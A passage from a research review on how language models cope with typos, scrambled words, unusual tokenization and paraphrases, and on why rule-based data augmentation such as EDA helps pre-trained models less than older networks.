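Comparing BERT with RoBERTa should also be informative, because BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, whereas much of RoBERTa's additional text came from the web. The results conflict. In a follow-up to their study of BERT, Kumar and colleagues found that RoBERTa was more stable under spelling noise than BERT and ALBERT, but did not determine why. Moradi and Samwald, however, found that character edits reduced RoBERTa's performance slightly more than BERT's on all five of their tasks.

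Other evidence comes from base models, which are pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. *Broken Tokens?* gave base models correctly spelled questions with every character as a separate token. The replies were full of misspellings, including "haviin gauests at your hoome", but some showed that the model had understood the question. The misspellings probably arose because the unusual tokens resembled misspelled text in the training data and the models continued in the same style.

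Exposure during pre-training is a weaker explanation for synonyms. The GloVe vectors in older networks were also trained on a very large body of text and covered many rare words, so BERT was not the first model exposed to them.

### Relying less on any one word

A swapped word should do less damage if the model draws its evidence from the whole text. For example, two classifiers might add up the evidence from each word and label a review favourable if the total is above zero. Both reach a total of 3.5 on the same review. In the first, "beautiful" contributes 3 and the other words contribute 0.5 together. In the second, seven words contribute 0.5 each. If a swap reverses the sign of a word's contribution, swapping "beautiful" lowers the first classifier's total to −2.5 and changes the label. One swap lowers the second classifier's total only to 2.5, and an attacker has to reverse four words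 to change the label.

Contextual vectors could spread evidence in this way, but probably not to a large extent. On long film reviews, TextFooler needed only slightly more edits to fool BERT than to fool an LSTM, and a large effect would have required many more.

Studies of word order give a little more support. Wang, Gu and colleagues cite two from 2021 which found that BERT-type models keep high accuracy on language-understanding tasks when the words are shuffled. These models seem to rely heavily on which words occur together, so moving one word may not matter much. However, Jin and colleagues' attacks often fool them by replacing important words. Attention can also spread the damage from a misspelled word, which may affect the vectors of its neighbours or draw attention away from more useful words.

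### Rebuilding words from their pieces

A typo usually splits a word into several tokens. Belinkov and Bisk's results with Nematus showed that subword tokens alone offer little protection, so a model has to learn to put the pieces back together, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues and finds signs of the process in a model's weights, without running any text through the model.

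In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rebuilds words that have been split into pieces. They took words that are normally one token, such as "cats", and split them into smaller tokens, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the model's input vector for the original word than to that of any other token. In the best layer, this was true for more than 80% of words.

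Typos made words harder to match to their correct spelling. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or inserted one, the best single layer matched only about 40% of words, and about 66% matched in at least one layer. Removing the preceding text lowered these rates only slightly, which agrees with the finding by Wang, Gu and colleagues that context adds little.

Many ordinary words have no single token, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They took the vector at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a word, and asked the model to repeat it. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote the whole word correctly 64% of the time. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words. The model therefore seems to have an internal vocabulary that is larger than its tokenizer's but has gaps.

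Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the pieces combine. They paired split words that the model rebuilt well with ones that it didn't. For example, "po" and "or" gave a vector close to the one for "poor", but the vector from "err" and "or" was not close to the one for "error". The last piece is the same in both, so any difference must come from the first.

When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one early attention layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final vector came to resemble "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, copying this output closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful one. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, closed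 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece.

Twelve models showed the same division of labour, within roughly the first 6% to 30% of layers. This processing can still fail on a correctly spelled word. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" barely changed the model's predictions for the next word. But when the split was "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A typo has the further disadvantage that its pieces don't spell the right word.

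### Does the model need the rebuilt words?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether a model uses the words it rebuilds from characters. They split multiple-choice questions into single characters and measured the share of the original tokens that they could recover from the model's vectors at each layer. They then removed only the part of each vector that pointed towards the original word. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they began in later layers. Word recovery and accuracy also fell when they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another in the early layers.

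These results are good evidence that the models use the rebuilt words, but the amount they rebuild doesn't explain why some models cope better than others. On easy science questions, Yang and colleagues could recover at most 54% of the original tokens from Qwen2.5 7B, which lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. They recovered up to 70% from Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 35.8 points. How early a model recovers tokens may matter more than how many it recovers. Only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in Llama's early layers, yet removing those caused most of the damage.

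Within a family of models, the larger ones coped much better:

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5 | 58.4 |

Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, ended at about 25%, which is what guessing would give with four options. Size alone is clearly not enough.

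Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for parts of a model that respond specifically to typos. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan", whose answer is "cygnet", and inserted a random character into an important word. To separate the effect of the typo from the effect of splitting a word into more tokens, they also split correctly spelled words into the same number of tokens. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that were more active for typos than for correct text, whether split or unsplit.

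Switching off these neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 cut accuracy on text with a typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean text fell even further, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons evidently have a more general role than repairing typos. The method also can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

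The results for attention heads, the units within an attention layer, were weaker still. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the heads that responded most to typos cut accuracy on text with a typo from 95% to 67%, but switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 33%. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use both nearby and more distant words to repair typos, and that the middle layers handle the wider context. They base this largely on where the active neurons are and on earlier studies of what those layers do, which is weaker evidence about the role of context than an experiment that removes the context.

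### GPT-4 and fully scrambled words

GPT-4 can tolerate even severe scrambling of words. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave models news sentences with the letters of every word in random order, such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", and asked for the originals. The news was recent, so the models were unlikely to have memorised it. Cao and colleagues then measured each answer's edit distance from the original, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. This distance was 95% lower for GPT-4's answers than for the scrambled text.

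The models other than GPT-4 did reasonably well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when every letter moved. Scrambling also hurt GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 on math word problems, where the models had worked examples to follow. Fully scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Scrambling a word severely damages its tokens but keeps all its letters. Those letters rule out almost every other word, and context can help with the rest. A typo that replaces or deletes a letter removes some of that information. Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's ability to read scrambled words might come from errors in its training text, from training to restore damaged text, or from its size. They couldn't test these explanations because OpenAI hadn't published the details.

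According to Wang, Gu and colleagues, a later study by Yu and colleagues (2024) also found several large models remarkably robust to scrambled words. But in Wang, Gu and colleagues' own paper, *Word Form Matters*, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't fully rebuild long words with all the inner letters scrambled. In its later layers, the vectors for these words moved away from the correct ones again. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who let GPT-4 write out its answer, whereas Wang, Gu and colleagues measured the model's internal vectors.

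### How tolerance develops during training

If pre-training makes models more tolerant of altered words, that tolerance should grow as pre-training goes on. Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested this in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, using copies of OLMo-2 7B, an openly published model, saved at successive points in its training. They altered programming problems either by splitting tokens into smaller valid ones without changing any letters, which they call retokenization, or by adding typos, doubling letters or replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys. In each case, on average, about half of the eligible tokens were candidates for change.

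For each layer ℓ, they compared the vectors at the last token of the problem:

x_ℓ = h_ℓ(altered text) − h_ℓ(normal text).

If an alteration made no difference, x would be zero. Jain and colleagues averaged x over many altered versions and measured the length of that average and how much the versions varied. During pre-training, the average shift for both odd splits and typos shrank, though never to zero, in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

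The shrinking shift fits the idea that pre-training teaches a model to treat different forms of the same text alike. But the measure doesn't adjust for the length of the vectors, so part of the change could come from a general change of scale. This possibility should be taken seriously because the trend reverses at the last layer, which differs from the layer before it only by a step that rescales the vector.

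Jain and colleagues also tested whether the model could still solve problems after they were retokenized. Its success rose gradually during pre-training, then sharply when the developers trained it to follow instructions. Its success on normal problems rose at the same stages, so its tolerance may be part of its general improvement.

*Broken Tokens?* also found that most of the improvement in replies came with instruction training. When questions were split into single characters, instruction-trained models answered fluently, but base models wrote nonsense, and at most 32% of the words in their replies were common English words. In tests on a small Llama model, the important factor was separating the question and answer into two conversation turns. A base model continues the text it receives, including its apparent misspellings, while an instruction-trained model can answer in normal English.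 Much of chat models' apparent tolerance may therefore come from how they write, because the base models could already understand some of the odd input.

### What else changed along with pre-training

BERT differed from the older networks in size, architecture, tokenizer and accuracy as well as in pre-training, and any of these could affect how well it handles altered words. The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason, since GloVe vectors were trained on far more. What the models learned from the text may matter more, because pre-training trains all of BERT's layers, not only its word embeddings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that learning from unlabelled data may itself improve robustness, as it does in image recognition.

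They call higher accuracy a "flawed explanation", since more accurate models don't always lose less on unfamiliar text. Yet accuracy and tolerance rose together in the OLMo-2 experiments. *Broken Tokens?* found a similar pattern across three instruction-trained models. The most accurate kept 93% of its performance when text was split into tokens at random, and the least accurate kept 73%.

Whether larger models do better also depends on the test. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT were no better with unfamiliar text, but larger Qwen and Gemma models were much better with single characters, and Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as the number of typos increased. The earlier results for ELMo and for Transformers trained only to translate make it unlikely that the Transformer design alone explains BERT's advantage.

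Comparing OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pre-training comes closest to isolating the effect of pre-training, because the checkpoints share one size, architecture and tokenizer. The shift that typos caused shrank in most layers as pre-training went on, which is evidence that pre-training matters. But the later checkpoints were also better at the task, so the experiment can't separate a specific tolerance for altered words from generally better language ability.

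## Why did rule-based data augmentation stop helping?

Adding randomly edited copies of training sentences raised the accuracy of LSTMs and convolutional networks by several points when labelled examples were scarce. The gain was smaller for BERT and close to zero for XLNet and RoBERTa, though pre-trained models still benefited on some tasks with very few examples per class. Nearly all of these results measure accuracy on unaltered text, and augmentation can change that accuracy without changing robustness to altered text, or the reverse.

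### Four random edits to one sentence

Easy Data Augmentation, or EDA, makes its extra training copies with four random operations. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, illustrated them on a line from a film review:

| Operation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| Synonym replacement | Replace n random words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
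| Random insertion | Put a synonym of a random word in a random place, n times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| Random swap | Exchange two random words, n times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Random deletion | Remove each word with probability p | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

Each copy gets one operation, picked at random. For synonym replacement, insertion and swaps, the number of edits is n = αl, where l is the number of words in the sentence, so a 20-word sentence gets two edits when α = 0.1. Deletion removes each word with probability p = α. Wei and Zou recommend 16 copies of each sentence for a training set of 500 sentences, and four copies for 5,000 or more.

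The edits are crude. Replacing "back" with "backward" uses the wrong sense of the word, and deleting "comedy" makes the sentence about a person. To check whether the original labels still fit, Wei and Zou compared a trained LSTM's internal vectors for altered and original sentences and found them close together. This shows only that the network treated the two alike, and a person might still have labeled some of the altered sentences differently.

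Averaged over five classification tasks with 500 training examples, EDA raised an LSTM's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.1% and a convolutional network's from 78.6% to 80.7%. With all the training data, the gains were less than a point. All four operations helped when they changed a small share of the words, but deleting up to half the words severely reduced accuracy. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for BERT because an earlier study had found a negligible gain with another pre-trained model, ULMFiT.

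### The test on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested this on six datasets covering five tasks: judging sentiment, separating subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions by type, rating sentence similarity, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or on the full sets of 3,900 to 8,700.

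They tried EDA, with an added check that synonyms had the right part of speech. They also tried back-translation, which rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. They translated each sentence into German, produced six English versions from the German, and kept the one that differed most from the original.

For every combination of model, dataset, size and method, they tried 30 random training settings three times each. They then trained 20 times with the best setting, kept the ten runs that did best on validation data, and averaged their test accuracy. The table shows the average gain from augmentation in percentage points, alongside Wei and Zou's results for the older networks.

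| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

The comparison slightly favors the pre-trained models, because their rows use the better result from EDA or back-translation, while the rows for the older networks use only EDA. The two studies also share only three datasets.

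With 500 training examples, BERT gained much less from augmentation than the LSTM did, but with 2,000 or more it gained about as much as the older networks. "Stopped helping" therefore describes XLNet and RoBERTa better than BERT. However, BERT's average gain depends heavily on MultiNLI, where back-translation raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 58.2% with 1,000 examples. Without that dataset, all of BERT's average gains fall well below one point. Longpre and colleagues' detailed results imply that, with 500 examples, EDA alone changed accuracy by an average of +0.9 points for BERT, −0.2 for XLNet and −0.6 for RoBERTa.

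The paper's description of its significance test is confusing. The most likely reading is that augmentation gave no significant gain in 43% of comparisons for BERT, 85% for XLNet and 87% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did significantly better without augmentation in 28% of its comparisons.

### Had pre-training already taught the same thing?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that augmentation and pre-training provide the same benefit. Training on an altered copy of an example teaches a model that the label can stay the same when the wording changes. A model pre-trained on billions of words already has the kinds of tolerance described in the previous section, so it learns little from a few more variants.

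The pattern across models fits this, since BERT had the least pre-training of the three and gained the most from augmentation. Longpre and colleagues also looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 in a random hundred. This suggests that augmentation and pre-training both help with unfamiliar words.

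This evidence is indirect because the three models differ in more than the amount of pre-training. The better models also had less room to improve. With 500 labelled examples and no augmentation, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on one set of film reviews, while BERT scored 89.8% with the full training set.

Besides varying the wording, augmentation gives the model more training on the same few examples. Repeating the examples unchanged does this too, which makes repetition a useful control. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, included it in a study of patent classification with 64 labels and only 165 real patents for training. They used BERT-for-Patents, a specialised version of BERT, and ModernBERT, a recent general encoder. They report F1 scores.

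| Training data | Number of texts | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patents only | 165 | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| Real patents, repeated | 22,630 | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| With EDA | 825 | 0.354 | 0.392 |
| With back-translation | 330 | 0.182 | 0.371 |
| With paraphrases by a language model | 16,633 | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| With new texts by a language model | 22,630 | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Repeating existing texts gave BERT-for-Patents almost all of the improvement without adding new sentences. ModernBERT, however, did better with EDA's 825 texts than with 22,630 repeated ones, so the changed wording probably helped. EDA's score for BERT-for-Patents varied too much between runs to support any conclusion.

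*Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń, 2025) reports a smaller effect of the same kind in online comments labelled with emotions. Tripling the number of examples of the five rarest emotions by duplicating them raised one pre-trained model's F1 on those emotions from 0.211 to 0.330.

### Rare classes and selective edits

Pre-trained models gained most from EDA where some classes had few examples. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 5,000 examples from each of seven datasets, then again with about 5,000 extra texts. The table gives F1 averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The "retrieved" column is another form of repetition, because its texts are real training examples that the method selects again.

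| Dataset | Largest class ÷ smallest | No extra texts | EDA | Paraphrases by a language model | Retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 1.3 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| News topics, 4 | 1.1 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 | 1.2 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Emotions, 6 | 9.5 | 0.801 | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.860 |
| Question types, 6 | 16 | 0.903 | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
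| Emotions, 13 | 16 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.597 |
| Emotions, 28 | 528 | 0.182 | 0.277 | 0.237 | 0.292 |

EDA made no real difference on the three balanced datasets but raised the score by 5 to 13 points on the others. Retrieving real texts worked just as well, so these gains don't show that DistilBERT needed practice with new wordings. They may also reflect extra training, because every run made three passes through its data, and doubling the data therefore doubled the training. EDA couldn't make up for missing examples either, as DistilBERT still scored zero on six of the 28 emotions, including grief and pride.

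Choosing which words to edit can add a little more. Guo, Han and Huang (2021), in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, trained a classifier on Chinese news and found that inserting "team" into a sentence about education made it predict "sport". Their method, selective text augmentation, looks for such misleading words. It first scores how strongly a word w goes with a class y:

score = p(w | y) × log[p(w | y) / p(w | other classes)],

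where p(w | y) is the word's frequency in texts of that class. In sports news, "basketball" and "team" both score highly. The method then compares each word's vector with the vector for the class name. "Basketball" is close to "sport" and counts as a real indicator, while "team" isn't and counts as a false one. The edits include deleting false indicators, inserting them into texts of other classes, and making copies that contain only the real indicators.

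On four news datasets with 500 to 2,000 training examples, a convolutional network averaged 52.6% without augmentation, 63.1% with EDA and 66.5% with selective edits. Guo and colleagues also tested very small pre-trained models on two of the datasets. With 500 examples in 20 categories, BERT-tiny scored 40.1% without augmentation, 47.8% with EDA and 49.5% with selective edits. Across their four tests on pre-trained models, EDA added 2 to 8 points, and selective edits added another 1 to 2.

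These gains are far larger than those Longpre and colleagues found with bigger models and tasks with at most six classes. Guo and colleagues made six altered copies of every text and did not test unaltered copies as a control, so part of the gain may come from extra training. The most useful single edit for the convolutional network was keeping only the real indicators, which does not teach synonyms. With 500 examples, this edit raised average accuracy from 39.7% to 51.4%, while replacing the indicators with synonyms raised it only to 40.1%.

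### Paraphrases written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence fluently, which EDA can't. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using small samples of training data and three new texts for each original. The last column shows the results with extra real examples in place of the new texts.

| Task and model | No extra texts | EDA | Paraphrases | Real examples |
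|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ModernBERT | 52.3 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Question types, ModernBERT | 50.8 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 74.3 |
| User requests, ModernBERT | 78.1 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Answering questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.1 | 36.9 | 36.0 | 43.3 |

EDA helped on every task, even with these recent models, but paraphrases usually helped more. Inoshita found the opposite on unbalanced datasets with 5,000 examples. The amount of data probably explains some of this difference. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT 267,300 times in all. They found paraphrases by GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 worth the cost only with about 5 to 20 original examples per class. Their cheaper alternative was a method in which BERT chooses words to insert, rather than EDA.

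That method cost about $0.30 and took 40 minutes to make 15 versions of each of 100 texts per class, while paraphrasing cost about $5 and took 70 minutes. EDA is cheaper still because it needs only a synonym dictionary. In the patent study, EDA made 660 texts in about three minutes on one ordinary processor. Paraphrasing took 45 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but produced 25 times as many texts. Inoshita's most elaborate language-model method took most of an hour to generate the texts for each training run, while fine-tuning DistilBERT took 13 seconds.

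Some reports of much larger gains look unreliable. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026) report that adding altered copies of 5,000 film reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 97.1%. They state that they altered only training data, but their test set has 1,000 reviews, a tenth of the originals and copies combined. A tenth of the originals would be 500. This suggests that they split the data after adding the copies, in which case BERT probably trained on near-copies of some test reviews.

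There is little evidence about using EDA to train large language models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) states that EDA often lowers their performance on most tasks, but gives no figures.

### Accuracy on clean text and robustness to typos

Longpre and colleagues tested their models only on unaltered text, so their results can't show whether augmentation made BERT more robust. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reported BLEU scores for Transformers that translate into English, both on clean text and on text with real misspellings in 25% to 54% of the words. During training, the researchers left 60% of words unchanged and made one random edit to each of the others, with equal shares of letter deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps.

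| Source language | Clean text, ordinary training | Clean text, training with typos | Misspelled text, ordinary training | Misspelled text, training with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 | 33.5 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 39.6 | 39.9 | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 27.5 | 27.1 | 16.6 | 18.9 |

A test on clean text alone would have suggested that the typos did nothing. On misspelled German, they recovered half of the lost quality.

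Belinkov and Bisk found that training on errors generated by rules barely helped with real errors, but none of their rules deleted letters. Karpukhin and colleagues found deletion the most useful of their four edits, and leaving it out cut the score on misspelled German from 23.3 to 15.0. Their training didn't help with Reddit posts, where new words, slang and unusual grammar are more common problems than typos.

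These translation models had no general language pre-training, so their gains don't contradict the idea that pre-training makes augmentation redundant. The gains also don't show that a pre-trained model would become equally robust. Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement when they trained BERT on synonym attacks.

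## How much accuracy do large language models lose to each kind of random edit?

Random misspellings usually lower the accuracy of recent large language models by a few percentage points, though one model lost 26 points. Most models lose almost no accuracy on careful paraphrases. The effect of inserted text varies most. A few stray quotation marks barely affect some models but halve the accuracy of others.

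Most of these figures come from three studies. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions of six standard multiple-choice tests and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, misspelled a fixed share of the words in each question they gave to 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, asked 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters to identify what a voice assistant's user wanted, such as to set an alarm. None of these researchers searched for the most harmful edits.

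The table shows accuracy on the original text minus accuracy on the edited text, in percentage points. Where a row names two models, their losses are in the same order.

| Model | Task | Edit | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Typos | About half of words | 4.3, 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Runs of 1 to 10 spaces | After 10% of characters | 6.5, 4.5 |
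| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Words split in two | 30% of words | 1.9, 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Quotation marks added | Five at each end | 1.9, 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Persona added | One per question | 1.0, 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Paraphrase with new words | Whole question | 0.1, 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Six benchmarks | Paraphrase with new sentence structure | Whole question | 0.4, 5.7 |
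| Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Six benchmarks | Quotation marks added | Five at each end | 16.5, 21.6 |
| Phi-4, Phi-3.5-mini | MMLU (exam questions) | Typos | 10% of words | 2.4, 2.8 |
| Phi-4, Phi-3.5-mini | MMLU | Typos | 50% of words | 6.8, 10.6 |
| Gemma 7B | MMLU | Typos | 50% of words | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Voice-assistant requests | Typos | One random draw | 1.3, 25.9 |
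| Average of 28 open models | Voice-assistant requests | Neighbouring words swapped | One random draw | 2.2 |

Comparisons between studies are rough, because "typo" means something different in each. In *perturber*, a paper about an IBM tool for editing test questions, Tran (2026) points out that researchers usually write their own code for these edits, and that small differences in that code make results hard to compare.

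### Worst cases and averages

Romanou and colleagues sort their edits into four groups. Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the deletion of very common words such as "the". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. For the paraphrase group, GPT-4o reworded each question by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing it freely.

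The headline figure for each group is the accuracy lost to its most harmful edit, averaged over the six benchmarks. By this measure, Opus lost 6.5 points to word-level edits and 0.4 to paraphrases, while GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7. But the word-level group has six edits and the others have three each, so it has more chances to include a very harmful one. When all the edits in each group are averaged, Opus lost 3.2 points to word-level edits and 0.1 to paraphrases, while GPT-5 lost 5.5 and 5.0. A typical paraphrase therefore hurt GPT-5's accuracy about as much as a typical word-level edit.

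Opus lost 6.5 points when the text contained runs of spaces, which often fell in the middle of words, where few people would type them. Typos lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and by only about 2% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

GPT-5's results are odd. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, but lowered that of Opus and the three largest open models by no more than 0.2. Every persona, emotional phrase and paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by between 4.0 and 5.7 points, yet padding hardly affected it. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and ran each test only once, so part of its loss may have little to do with the edits. The averages are also imprecise because they cover only six benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

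The set-up probably understated the ability of both commercial models. On unedited questions, the open Qwen3 32B scored 81.5%, ahead of Opus at 78.6% and GPT-5 at 74.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and these losses may not apply to the newer models.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from answers that a program could not extract. Each model had to put the letter of its answer inside a tag for the program to find. When the prompt included worked examples, added quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is well below what guessing would achieve, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form.

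### Did the questions keep their answers?

Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They used GPT-5, set to reason more than in the main test, to check the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 found a fault in 5 of 2,400 edited questions (0.2%). For example, splitting the words in "greater than" could obscure a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

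Three experts checked 840 questions, 35 for each combination of benchmark and edit, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 passed almost all of these questions, the experts must have rejected about 6% of them. A model can still guess the answer to a faulty question, but a 6% fault rate could explain a good part of a 4-point loss.

The typo setting was also heavy. Each word had a 50% chance of being selected, and each character in a selected word had a 50% chance of a typo. Taken literally, this alters about a quarter of all characters. In Chen, Gao and colleagues' study, annotators rejected most successful typo attacks that altered 30% of the characters, though such attacks may be more damaging than random typos.

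Tran applied a stricter test by checking whether the edited text still had the same meaning. A Llama model classified 74% of the word-level edits and all the formatting and padding edits as preserving meaning. Tran's word-level edits also include synonym swaps.

### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model may get a question wrong in every version because it is hard, or only in some versions because the model is sensitive to the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Write Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, D for the question and P for the version of it. Then

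Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

E_P[Y | D] is the model's accuracy on one question, averaged over its versions. The first term on the right measures how much this accuracy differs between questions, which reflects their difficulty. The second measures how much the result changes between versions of the same question. A model's brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

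Suppose a test has four questions, each in many versions. A model is right on every version of the first two questions, half the versions of the third, and none of the fourth. Its accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question's results vary between versions, and they contribute 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.0625 to that total. The brittleness score is 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%. If the model were right on 62.5% of the versions of every question, its accuracy would be the same but its brittleness score would be 100%.

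Romanou and colleagues found scores of around 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. The wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Question difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks, which cover school science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions.

But a high brittleness score doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every version and answers the other two correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness score is about 50% because the questions vary so little in difficulty. The score also depends on which edits the researchers include. And because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, any random variation between runs counts as brittleness.

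Even small losses can affect comparisons between models. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though some of the models had similar scores to begin with. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were less than two points apart.

An average loss near zero can also hide many changed answers. Tran replaced words in a set of school science questions with words that people easily confuse with them. About 50 of each model's answers changed, but average accuracy hardly moved for any model because the edit turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

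### Does reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, helped Opus only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested it with the three most harmful word-level edits: typos, deleted common words and runs of spaces.

| Prompt | Original questions (%) | Edited questions (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
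| With chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on both sets of questions, but it reduced the loss by only 0.41 points, or about a seventh. The same three edits lowered Opus's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main test. Losses are probably lower in the chain-of-thought analysis because it pools the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, and excludes questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer.

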